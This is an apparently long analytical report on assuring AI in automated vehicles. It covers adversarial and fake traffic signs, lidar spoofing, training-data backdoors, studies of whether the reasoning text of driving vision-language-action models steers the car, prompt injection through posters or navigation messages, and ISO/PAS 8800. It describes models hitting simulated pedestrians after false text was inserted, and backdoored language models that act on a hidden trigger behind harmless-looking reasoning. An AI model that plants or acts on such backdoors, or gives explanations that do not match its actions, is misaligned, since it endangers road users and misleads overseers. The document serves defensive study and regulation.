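Because the car stores a sign once it has recognised it, a defence against hiding attacks has to work only once during the approach, whereas a defence against fake signs has to work every time. If a detector has a 90% chance of catching a fake in each stretch, independently of the others, it catches the fake in all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. A detector that performs well on individual images may therefore offer rather weak protection against fake signs.

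### Maps and other sensors

A map that stores the positions of permanent signs can let a vehicle stop even if a sticker hides the stop sign. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera. This suggests that checking a map, a simple defence, may be uncommon in ordinary cars, though it doesn't prove that these cars lack such a check.

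The map check is less useful against fake signs. A vehicle that ignored every sign missing from its map would drive past a temporary stop sign at roadworks, so the loss of normal accuracy could be dangerous here. A vehicle that obeyed whichever was stricter, the map or the camera, would stop at the roadworks but would also brake for a fake sign. An attacker who knew this rule would put the fake where a temporary sign is plausible. An attacker could also interfere with the vehicle's satellite positioning so that it looks up the wrong part of the map.

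Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is a good defence against some phantoms because it can show, for example, that a projected pedestrian has no body. But neither lidar nor radar can normally read what is printed on a sign, so a vehicle with both still depends mainly on its cameras to distinguish a stop sign from an advertisement of the same size and shape.

Sensor fusion makes it harder, but not impossible, to attack the detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled camera and lidar together and evaded all the fusion-based detectors tested. Attackers can also use false laser signals. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, researchers demonstrated this in 2025 from 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains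 that whether such signals lead to a collision depends partly on how much weight the vehicle gives to lidar.

Zhou and colleagues used recorded driving data to measure how five algorithms that combine camera and radar perform when one of the two sensors is disturbed. They tested eight camera disturbances and three radar disturbances. Moderate camera disturbances made object detection and distance estimates much worse, even though the radar data were intact. The algorithms relied mostly on the camera, so the radar couldn't compensate. Seven of the eight camera disturbances were forms of blur, so the result is relevant to dirt and vibration as well as to attacks, but it provides little evidence about stickers.

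There is still little research on attacks against sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few dealt with fusion. Researchers often recommended fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they had just demonstrated. Khan and colleagues also proposed a combined attack on two sensors, but tested it only in simulation. *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) states that fusion is harder to attack than a single sensor, but presents computer-generated objects that fool both single-sensor and fusion detectors. A manufacturer shouldn't get credit for a second sensor without showing that the vehicle still works when the first one is wrong.

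### Controlling the training data

The measures so far do little against a backdoor, which an attacker can plant through the training data or a supplier's model. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a slide deck from an industry association, recommends validating and cleaning the data, tracking versions, checking integrity, verifying suppliers and recording where models come from.

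An integrity check typically computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with the one recorded when the developer approved the file. This reveals later tampering with very little computation and no effect on accuracy, but it doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when it was approved. Cleaning the data can catch such files, but may also remove rare genuine examples. For instance, a filter that deletes every picture of a sign with a sticker on it would remove the poisoned examples along with the genuine ones that teach the network to cope with stickers.

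A careful attacker would poison only a few training pictures and make them look ordinary. Fernández Llorca and colleagues say that detecting backdoors in a finished network is an open problem, and suggest using several methods that rest on different assumptions. An auditor can check whether the developer controlled the data, but can't currently certify that a network has no backdoor.

### What a test could require

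The digital attack in the German trial audit tested a classifier on its own, so it couldn't have revealed the effect of memory. A better requirement would cover the vehicle's behaviour over its whole approach to a sign. For each type of sign the ADS relies on, the vehicle would have to respond correctly in a given share of approaches, at stated speeds, distances and light levels. Hidden and fake signs would need separate limits, because a good average could conceal a serious weakness against fakes.

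The requirement should also define the attacker. Fernández Llorca and colleagues find no scientific consensus on how to limit the changes to an image in tests for automated vehicles. In a physical test, regulators could instead limit the size and position of the printed pattern. The test should assume that the attacker knows about the vehicle's defences, so an independent auditor with confidential access to the network would have to design the patterns. The manufacturer would report accuracy on ordinary signs with and without each defence, and the rate of false alarms. Auditors would repeat the test after significant updates to the network and when attack methods improve.

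Three runs are far too few. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a vehicle has to complete 299 independent runs without a failure. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 runs with one car, so 299 would take over 14 hours for each attack and set of conditions. That is practical for a few attacks but not for dozens, which is another reason to limit the list to attacks that have worked on real vehicles.

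Fernández Llorca and colleagues want audit tests to stay secret so that manufacturers can't tune their networks to pass them. But manufacturers need to know in advance what an approval authority will require. The authority could meet both needs by publishing the driving conditions, the limits on the attacker and the pass marks, and keeping only the printed patterns secret.

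## End-to-end driving models and the demand for explanations

Researchers could tell that a sticker had hidden a stop sign from the car because the car normally displays the signs it recognises. Some newer driving systems have no intermediate result of this kind. In end-to-end driving, one neural network maps camera images and other sensor data to a path or to control commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human drivers, adjusting it until its path comes close to the driver's.

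*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares end-to-end models with the older modular design. In a modular system, engineers can trace an error to its source more easily, but errors also accumulate from one module to the next. End-to-end training optimizes the whole network for good driving but makes it less explainable.

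### What an assessor can no longer check

If a modular shuttle fails to brake for a cyclist, the assessor can check its list of detected objects. If the cyclist is missing, perception failed. If the cyclist is listed with the wrong predicted path, prediction failed. If both are correct, the fault is probably in the planner. Each of these faults violates a different requirement, and the developer can test each repair separately.

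With an end-to-end network, the assessor may have only the path to examine. The assessor then can't directly check a requirement to detect cyclists at 50 metres, because the network doesn't output its detections. The German catalogue's distinction between the AI subsystem and the whole vehicle also loses much of its purpose when the subsystem does nearly all of the driving.

The loss isn't always complete. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe hybrid designs that keep several modules but train them together for planning. Developers can also add an output that lists objects or labels the scene. However, a correct list is weak evidence about the chosen path if the driving part of the network doesn't use that output.

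### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) seem to offer a replacement for the missing list. A VLA is a driving network built on a language model that accepts images. Many VLAs state a reason in words before they produce a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in detail and presents it as a practical way to move towards Level 4.

In the experiments, the model receives images from two front cameras and data on the car's recent motion. It can also take text, such as navigation instructions. It first generates a short explanation, for example that the car should move right within its lane because a stopped truck blocks the left side. A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for each tenth of a second. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

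The action expert starts with random numbers and moves them step by step towards a realistic drive. If *a*ₜ stands for the numbers at stage *t*, *o* for the images and recent motion, and *r* for the reasoning text, each step is

*a*ₜ₊δ = *a*ₜ + δ · *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, *r*).

The network calculates *v*, the direction of each step. In training, developers mix a recorded human drive *a* with random noise ε and penalise the network when *v* differs from *a* − ε, the direct route from the noise to the drive. With a step size of δ = 0.1, the route takes ten steps.

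The formula contains both *o* and *r*. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert can use the language model's internal results for both the images and the text. The network could therefore learn to rely on the images and ignore the text, so this architecture doesn't guarantee that the path follows the stated reason. The connection is even weaker in some other models, which, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path explicitly depend on the text.

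Nvidia trained and tested its models on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. It trained them to explain their decisions using 700,000 video clips with written explanations. To write an explanation, a labeller examines the two seconds before a decision for possible causes, watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and connects the two in a sentence. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of these labels, and people verified roughly a tenth. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the labels are an observer's guesses, and a model that imitates them learns to write what an observer would find convincing.

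In a final stage, the model generates several answers to the same scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference. A rule-based check gives one point if the manoeuvre in the text matches the one in the path, and zero otherwise. The rest of the reward favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

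Learning to give reasons improved the model's predicted paths. On difficult scenes, Nvidia had each model predict six paths and measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path over six seconds. The average distance was 0.868 metres for the model trained with reasons and 0.994 metres for one trained only on paths. But reasons can improve training without accurately describing how the model arrived at its path.

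### A passenger, an engineer and an investigator

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar where one group defined an explanation as a representation of information that makes a typical member of a given audience understand the thing in question. In the group's example, a navigation system leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on because of an accident. The log of traffic messages explains this to an engineer, but the driver needs something simpler, such as an accident symbol on the map.

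If a driverless shuttle stops abruptly, a passenger may be satisfied with the explanation "stopping for a pedestrian". The explanation is plausible if it fits what the passenger can see, but it could still be false, because the network might have reacted to a shadow beside the pedestrian.

An engineer needs an explanation that is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition. For a one-step explanation *z*, observations *o* and action *a*, it reduces to

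*P*(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *o*) = *P*(*a* | *z*′).

The "do" means that an experimenter replaces the model's explanation with *z*′. The equation requires the images to affect the path only through the explanation. That is probably stricter than is desirable for explanations in ordinary sentences. "Move left around the truck" doesn't give the truck's position to within ten centimetres, so a safe model has to use the images as well. A more practical test is to change the explanation and measure whether the path changes in the right direction, and by how much.

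An accident investigator has to find the cause of a particular crash and convince people who may not trust the manufacturer. The sentence that the model generated before the crash can suggest a cause but can't prove it. If the vehicle recorded its camera images, the investigator can remove a pedestrian from them, run the model again and see whether it still plans to stop. A model like Alpamayo starts from random numbers, so the vehicle would have to record those too, because the same images could otherwise produce a different path.

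### Do the stated reasons steer the car?

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by changing the reasoning text while keeping the images the same. It measured the average distance between the new and original paths, then subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table expresses each shift as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

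| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten as a different one |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting Alpamayo's reasoning has no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a wrong decision in the text shifts the path. This suggests that the text is usually redundant, because the images lead to much the same path, and that it matters mainly when it conflicts with the images.

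Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. That conclusion depends partly on the comparison with blanking the cameras, which is a drastic change. In absolute terms, the rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, a large difference for a car that has to stop before a crossing.

Alpamayo did worse on a simpler check. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's unedited text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 (46%), which is about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. A car that moves slightly to the right within a lane that curves left will still end up on the left, so some of the apparent contradictions may be due to bends in the road.

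Manalu and colleagues also erased the object given as the reason in the model's text. The new text never mentioned that object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

Agreement between words and motion can be misleading too. *VLADriveBench* (2026), by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, tested ORION and Alpamayo in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION looked more faithful because its text and motion agreed 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation. The team then took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. The meaning of the text therefore had little to do with the effect. ORION's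 words and motion probably agree because both respond to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a warning about a car on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have without the warning. They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre in three out of four. Without the false text, it had always stopped. It stopped for a stationary car in all four runs despite the false text, apparently because the car was conspicuous enough, but four runs can't exclude a crash rate as high as 53%. CARLA's images also differ from Alpamayo's training data, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence when the images are familiar.

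In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, but they tested only one scene, so this is weaker evidence than the other two studies. Their main experiment asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. A model's share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its paths (correlation −0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

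A reason also has to be correct. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand. Fifty had unreliable reasons, mostly because the text relied on something the images didn't support. In 26 of the other 100, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. That left 74 of the 150 outputs, just under half, with both a reliable reason and a path that followed it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share in ordinary traffic may be higher. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

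### Does approval require explanations?

The title of Markus Borg's contribution to the 2019 seminar, "Explainability First!", sums up one side of this dispute. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explainability is essential for trust in end-to-end driving and can also contribute to the safety analysis. They cite earlier research that listed four safety problems of machine learning in cars, including a lack of interpretability and measured error rates that may not be reliable in practice.

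The best argument for demanding explanations is that they could help with situations nobody has tested. An explanation could reveal a hidden flaw, such as recognising stop signs by the junctions behind them, before the flaw causes a crash. It could also show whether a repair has removed the cause of an error or only corrected that one instance.

The opposing view is that a safety case can rest on measured performance, monitoring and recorded data. Authorities would judge the vehicle by how often it fails in its ODD, and nobody would have to know why it chose a particular path. Foutter and colleagues provide some indirect support for this view with a comparison of two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples. The further-trained version often predicted better paths even when its reasons were no better, or were worse. If driving can improve without better explanations, their quality is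 a poor measure of safety.

Rare events are hard to assess statistically. To show with 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the developer retrains the network. Simulation can provide many more kilometres, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles real roads.

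Runtime monitors can fill part of this gap. Yu and colleagues describe monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted motion of surrounding road users and hand control to a simpler fallback system if they detect danger. Such a monitor needs the positions of other road users, so the system again needs the list of objects that the end-to-end network had made unnecessary. An assessor can check that list against a specification. But the monitor probably needs neural networks of its own, and it helps little if it fails in the same situations as the driving network.

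The two sides could settle much of this by measuring whether explanations help to predict failures. Yu and colleagues began to test this on the 100 outputs that had reliable reasons. Where the path contradicted the reason, 7 of 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of 74 where it didn't. An explanation can therefore be a useful warning signal even if it isn't faithful. However, a vehicle that responded to every contradiction would have had 19 false alarms in addition to catching the 7 unsafe paths. People had also removed the unreliable reasons beforehand, which isn't possible in a moving car.

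### Two possible guidelines

A guideline written by proponents of explanations would require the developer to show that the explanations are faithful. A tester would change "proceed" to "stop" in the explanation and check that the path changes to match in a stated share of scenes. Paraphrasing the explanation should change the path very little. Removing the object it names from the scene should change both the text and the path, unless there is another reason for the same manoeuvre. The guideline would also limit how often the text may cite things that aren't in the scene. These requirements go well beyond the German Requirement 33, which the auditors of the traffic-sign network checked by looking at heat maps.

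A model can pass the faithfulness test by doing something dangerous. Alpamayo 1.5 did this when it followed text describing the road as clear and hit the pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off, since a close connection between text and driving makes the explanation more informative but also lets errors in the text affect the driving. They suggest limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. One way would be to let the text make the vehicle more cautious but never less cautious than an independent monitor allows, though false warnings can then cause sudden braking.

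The guideline favored by opponents of mandatory explanations would make explanations optional. It would set failure limits for defined driving situations, with stricter limits for more severe outcomes, and require an independent monitor with measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms. The vehicle would have to record its inputs, random numbers and software version so that investigators could reproduce a decision. The manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after retraining, report serious events and restrict the service if the failure rate rose.

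On present evidence, the second guideline is more practical, because a general duty to explain every decision in words would mostly produce plausible sentences, which current models already generate. But it should include one condition from the other side: a manufacturer who cites explanations as evidence of safety must first pass an intervention test, so that authorities don't give credit for explanations that merely sound right.

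### What language models add to the attack surface

A language model can take instructions as text, which gives attackers another way to attack it. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) describes two main threats. In jailbreaking, an attacker gets a model to produce content that its developer tried to prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to override the system's constraints. The text may be hidden in outside material, such as a web page. For a driving model, it could be printed on a poster or contained in a manipulated message from a navigation service.

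Conti and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on language models in mobility and found that only two implemented any security measures. Most of the papers are about predicting or managing traffic, so this is weak evidence about driving models. The Uber experiments are more relevant, but the researchers replaced the reasoning text from inside the software. They showed what could happen if an attacker controlled that text, but did not show that anyone can do this from the roadside.

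Ignoring the meaning of its reasoning does not necessarily make a model like ORION safer. The repeated word "depicts" moved ORION's path more than a sensible text did. An attacker could search for such words automatically, and a filter for dangerous instructions would probably miss them.

The stated reasons are also unlikely to expose a backdoor. Yu and colleagues mention earlier research in which poisoned language models acted on a hidden trigger while producing harmless-looking reasoning. An attacker could plant a backdoor at several points, since developers of a VLA may take the base model from one supplier and use another company's model to write the training labels. Nguyen and colleagues downloaded the weights of all the models they tested from public repositories. An attacker can do the same and design attacks with full knowledge of the network, although some of these attacks may fail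 if the car's manufacturer has trained the model further.

A guideline could reduce these risks by restricting navigation commands to a fixed vocabulary and keeping passengers' requests separate from safety instructions. Manufacturers would also have to control where base models and machine-written labels come from, as they would for other training data. Auditors could place printed instructions in several languages, along with some nonsense words, beside a test track and measure whether the vehicle's path changes.

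## ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety

On 13 December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a framework for what evidence developers of driving networks need to collect and at which stage. It is the most direct response yet to the 2023 German complaint that vehicle standards don't address the vulnerabilities of neural networks.

### Scope and obligations

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a 172-page document that applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its scope extends beyond automated driving. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800.

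ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to the older standards and the development of AI outside the vehicle to other guidance. It covers the general principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, and ISO gives DNNs as an example of such a method. Two annexes are still relevant to DNNs. One lists the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the other covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, which is one of the points where ISO 26262 fits such networks badly.

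A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. Its use is voluntary, but a company that claims conformity must meet the requirements marked with "shall". A carmaker could make the specification binding on a supplier by contract, and an approval authority could treat it as a sign of good practice.

### From a risk limit to a requirement

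According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the specification's life cycle extends ISO 26262's V-shaped process. The life cycle begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to the AI system.

Suppose that a Level 4 shuttle drives through a city at up to 50 km/h, day and night, and must stop for pedestrians. All the numbers for this shuttle are illustrative, and none comes from ISO. If the shuttle takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at *a* = 4 m/s² on a wet road, its stopping distance from speed *v* = 13.9 m/s is

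*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≈ 7 + 24 = 31 metres.

The developers require the shuttle to detect pedestrians at 40 metres, which includes a margin. They also require it to miss no more than one in 100,000 pedestrians who step into its path at night. A third requirement must limit false detections, because a network could otherwise avoid missing anyone by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

The limit of one in 100,000 has to come from outside ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues list principles from ISO 21448 for choosing such a limit. For example, the new system should be at least as good as the one it replaces, or the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. People can use these principles to justify very different limits. If each of 100 shuttles meets one such pedestrian a night, a limit of one in 100,000 allows a miss about every 2.7 years, which some cities might find unacceptable.

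The developer then has to convert the limit for the vehicle into targets for the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that this has already been done, and says that for Level 3 systems it hasn't. This is a serious gap, because the conversion determines how good the network has to be.

ISO/PAS 8800 does regulate the next step, in which developers must define the range of inputs, such as street lighting, weather and clothing, and refine the requirements for the network. Each refined requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors.

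A published example shows how easily a requirement can change its meaning when it is turned into a metric. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a stop-sign detector for a self-driving vehicle. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO committee behind the specification. The vehicle-level analysis requires the network to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Hawkins turns this and two other requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines the share of signs the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

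But a network that found 92% of the signs and made no false detections would have an average precision of about 0.92 for stop signs, so it would pass the refined requirement and fail the original one. Hawkins points out that developers have to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and this case shows why documenting a trace between the requirements isn't enough.

### Data for the night

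The specification also requires a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements to verification, validation and maintenance. Developers must look for shortcomings in the data that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures.

For the shuttle, they might distinguish three kinds of street lighting, three kinds of weather, three kinds of clothing and four kinds of pedestrian, including children and wheelchair users. That makes 108 combinations. To have 50 different people in each, they need 5,400 pedestrians.

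The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins lists six features for the stop-sign example, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four values each. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires samples of each viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, so if every combination were viable, each would have an average of only 0.7 images per class. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, some of them made with generative AI, and checks random samples of these. This is practical, but the network may then learn from generated rain that looks different from real rain.

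The dataset comes from German roads and closely resembles the one in the German trial audit. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing but doesn't mention keeping all pictures of the same physical sign together. If pictures of one sign end up in both the training and test data, the internal test could overestimate performance. The final verification should reveal any such overestimate, because it uses a separate dataset created by people outside the development team.

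The specification also calls for developers to identify safety-related properties of their data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses these properties to compare datasets and tools. One data-validation tool, for instance, explicitly supports integrity, timeliness, traceability and verifiability. Such tools can report a change in the data, but an engineer still has to notice when the dataset lacks a relevant case, such as images of a wheelchair user in the rain.

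### A second sensor

Developers must justify their choice of AI technology and take sufficient measures to meet the safety requirements. These measures can change the architecture, the development process or both, and developers must provide an argument that they are effective. Developers must also check whether differences between the development computers and the vehicle's computer could affect safety.

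Suppose that the shuttle's ordinary camera misses one in 1,000 pedestrians at night. This is far from the limit, so the developers add a thermal camera with its own network, and the shuttle brakes if either network detects someone. The probability that both miss is

*P*(camera misses) × *P*(thermal misses, given that the camera missed) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

The second factor covers only the pedestrians that the ordinary camera missed. If the thermal camera misses one in 100 pedestrians overall but one in ten of these, perhaps because fog affects both cameras, the shuttle misses one in 10,000 and fails.

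### Testing the parts and the whole

The specification requires tests of both the integrated AI system and the AI components that can run on their own. Each component test must have pass/fail criteria. A final validation then checks that the AI system meets its requirements inside the vehicle.

To show with 95% confidence that the ordinary camera misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians, the developers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Testing the combined limit of one in 100,000 directly would take about 300,000. Testing the two cameras separately would take about as many. To show that the thermal camera misses fewer than one in 100 of the pedestrians that the ordinary camera missed, the developers first need 299 such pedestrians. If the ordinary camera misses one pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, finding them takes about 299,000 encounters.

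The developers could save time by provoking misses, for example with people in black clothes on unlit streets. An assessor would then have to judge whether these misses resemble the ones in service. Black clothes hardly affect a thermal camera, so such a test could make the combination look safer than it is in fog.

Hawkins reports that the selected stop-sign network kept its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim was to show that the network copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver. However, Hawkins doesn't give human results for the same images or the visibility in metres that corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, so the test, though precise, doesn't yet support that comparison.

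Testers may combine several methods from ISO 26262 to choose test cases. One of them, grouping inputs that the software should treat alike, is unreliable for neural networks, so testers should probably rely more on error guessing and on testing the limits of the input range.

The specification is most useful when a network passes only in some conditions. Suppose the cameras meet the limit under street lamps but not on unlit streets. The developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team could make the network safe enough without retraining it, either by excluding unlit streets from the ODD or by limiting the speed there to 30 km/h, which reduces the stopping distance from 31 metres to 13.

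### The assurance argument

All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI system. For the shuttle, the top claim might be that the AI system detects pedestrians at night well enough for its ODD. Supporting claims, each with its evidence and assumptions, cover the requirements, the data, the two cameras and the tests.

In the August 2024 draft, the annex with a sample argument also has "assurance claim points", which mark where a developer should explain why an assumption, inference or piece of evidence deserves confidence. The shuttle's developers could use one to justify assuming that the 5,400 people in the dataset resemble the people on its route.

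*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the specification treats the safety argument as an activity across the whole life cycle. Developers who write the argument only at the end will tend to look for evidence that fits it. Even an argument written early comes from people who want to sell the vehicle, so it also needs careful outside review.

### After release

Developers must plan how to collect data from vehicles in use, assess new risks and respond to them. The specification also covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval, and calls for regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument.

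The second camera also helps here. If the ordinary camera misses one in 1,000 pedestrians, the fleet of 100 shuttles should record about three a month that only the thermal camera detected. Ten in one month would be a clear warning, since chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in 800. Developers could then investigate possible causes, such as new street lamps or a winter fashion for dark coats, before anyone was hurt. Pedestrians whom both cameras miss leave no such record, so developers also need reports of collisions and near misses.

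*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor that checks an AI component against formal rules, can move the vehicle to a safe state, and logs violations so that developers can improve the network. It presents this as a clear path to certification under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. That seems optimistic, because the log contains only the violations that the monitor detected, and somebody still has to decide how many are acceptable.

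### Why there is no pass mark

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no numerical threshold for performance. ISO explains that AI has too many applications and is developing too quickly for detailed process or product requirements to be possible. The specification gives guidance on designing thresholds and includes an annex on typical metrics, but developers choose the values.

A single number would make little sense for both an engine controller and a pedestrian detector. Without one, however, conformity is little indication of how safe a system is, as with the German Requirement 7. Whoever evaluates the argument decides what terms such as "sufficient measures" mean.

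For a narrow function, an authority could fill the gap with an agreed test. For example, it could require the shuttle to stop for a dark-clothed dummy at a stated light level in 299 out of 299 runs. This would make manufacturers' systems comparable, but manufacturers would also tune them to the dummy. The life cycle partly remedies this by requiring evidence about the rest of the input range.

### Which weaknesses the documents cover

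The draft's annex on measures lists several for robustness and generalisation, such as robust learning, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and estimating the network's uncertainty. For explainability, it lists interpretable features inside the network and saliency maps, which are heat maps like those in the German trial audit. The annex is informative, so a developer can conform without using any of these measures.

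Deliberate attacks fit less easily into ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's statement of scope lists insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention attackers. The shuttle still needs a separate threat analysis, even if developers could treat an adversarial sticker as one more cause of a wrong output. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is meaningless when an attacker chooses the one case that the system misses.

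Pavlitska compared standards by whether they cover five weaknesses of DNNs. The table shows part of the result.

| Document | Generalisation | Efficiency | Explainability | Plausibility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | No | No | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
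| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry for ISO/PAS 8800 on explainability in Pavlitska's comparison is probably a mistake. Pavlitska's text says the specification directly addresses explainability, and a footnote cites it as a standard that refers to the topic. The measures in the draft support the text. The comparison also dates the specification to 2022, two years too early.

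Even a correct "yes" means only that a document addresses a weakness. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 would merit a "yes" for explainability, but a network that nobody can explain might still conform to it.

### Three neighbouring documents

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of a complete ADS, so the shuttle's developers could use it for the vehicle-level analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", which suggests that the annex addresses attacks more clearly than ISO/PAS 8800 does.

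UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous products. It has long lists of topics that a safety case must address, but it prescribes no design and sets no pass mark for driving performance. Pavlitska notes that it explicitly lists adversarial vulnerability and non-determinism (different results from the same input) as problems of DNNs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Developers will find it useful for checking their assurance argument for gaps.

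ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies uses of AI by the AI's task, and AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can deal with them. Existing standards are enough for Class I technologies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many of the report's ideas to vehicles but doesn't adopt its classes. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2024), which will contain examples of application, became a registered project in May 2024.

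### Experience from use

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a neural network that estimates a battery's charge. The study first separates the parts of the system that ISO 26262 still covers from those that need ISO/PAS 8800. It assigns the AI system and its models to ISO/PAS 8800, and it can leave out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors. This division is fairly clear, but it would be harder to make for an end-to-end driving network, where the AI system is most of the vehicle's software.

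Abbaspour and colleagues applied the specification to perception for their hands-off motorway feature, although they had assigned it no ASIL in their hazard analysis. This was sensible because the specification applies wherever AI could receive safety requirements, which can come from ISO 21448 as well as ISO 26262.

Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that automotive AI standards covered data and the life cycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses much of this criticism with substantial guidance on both.

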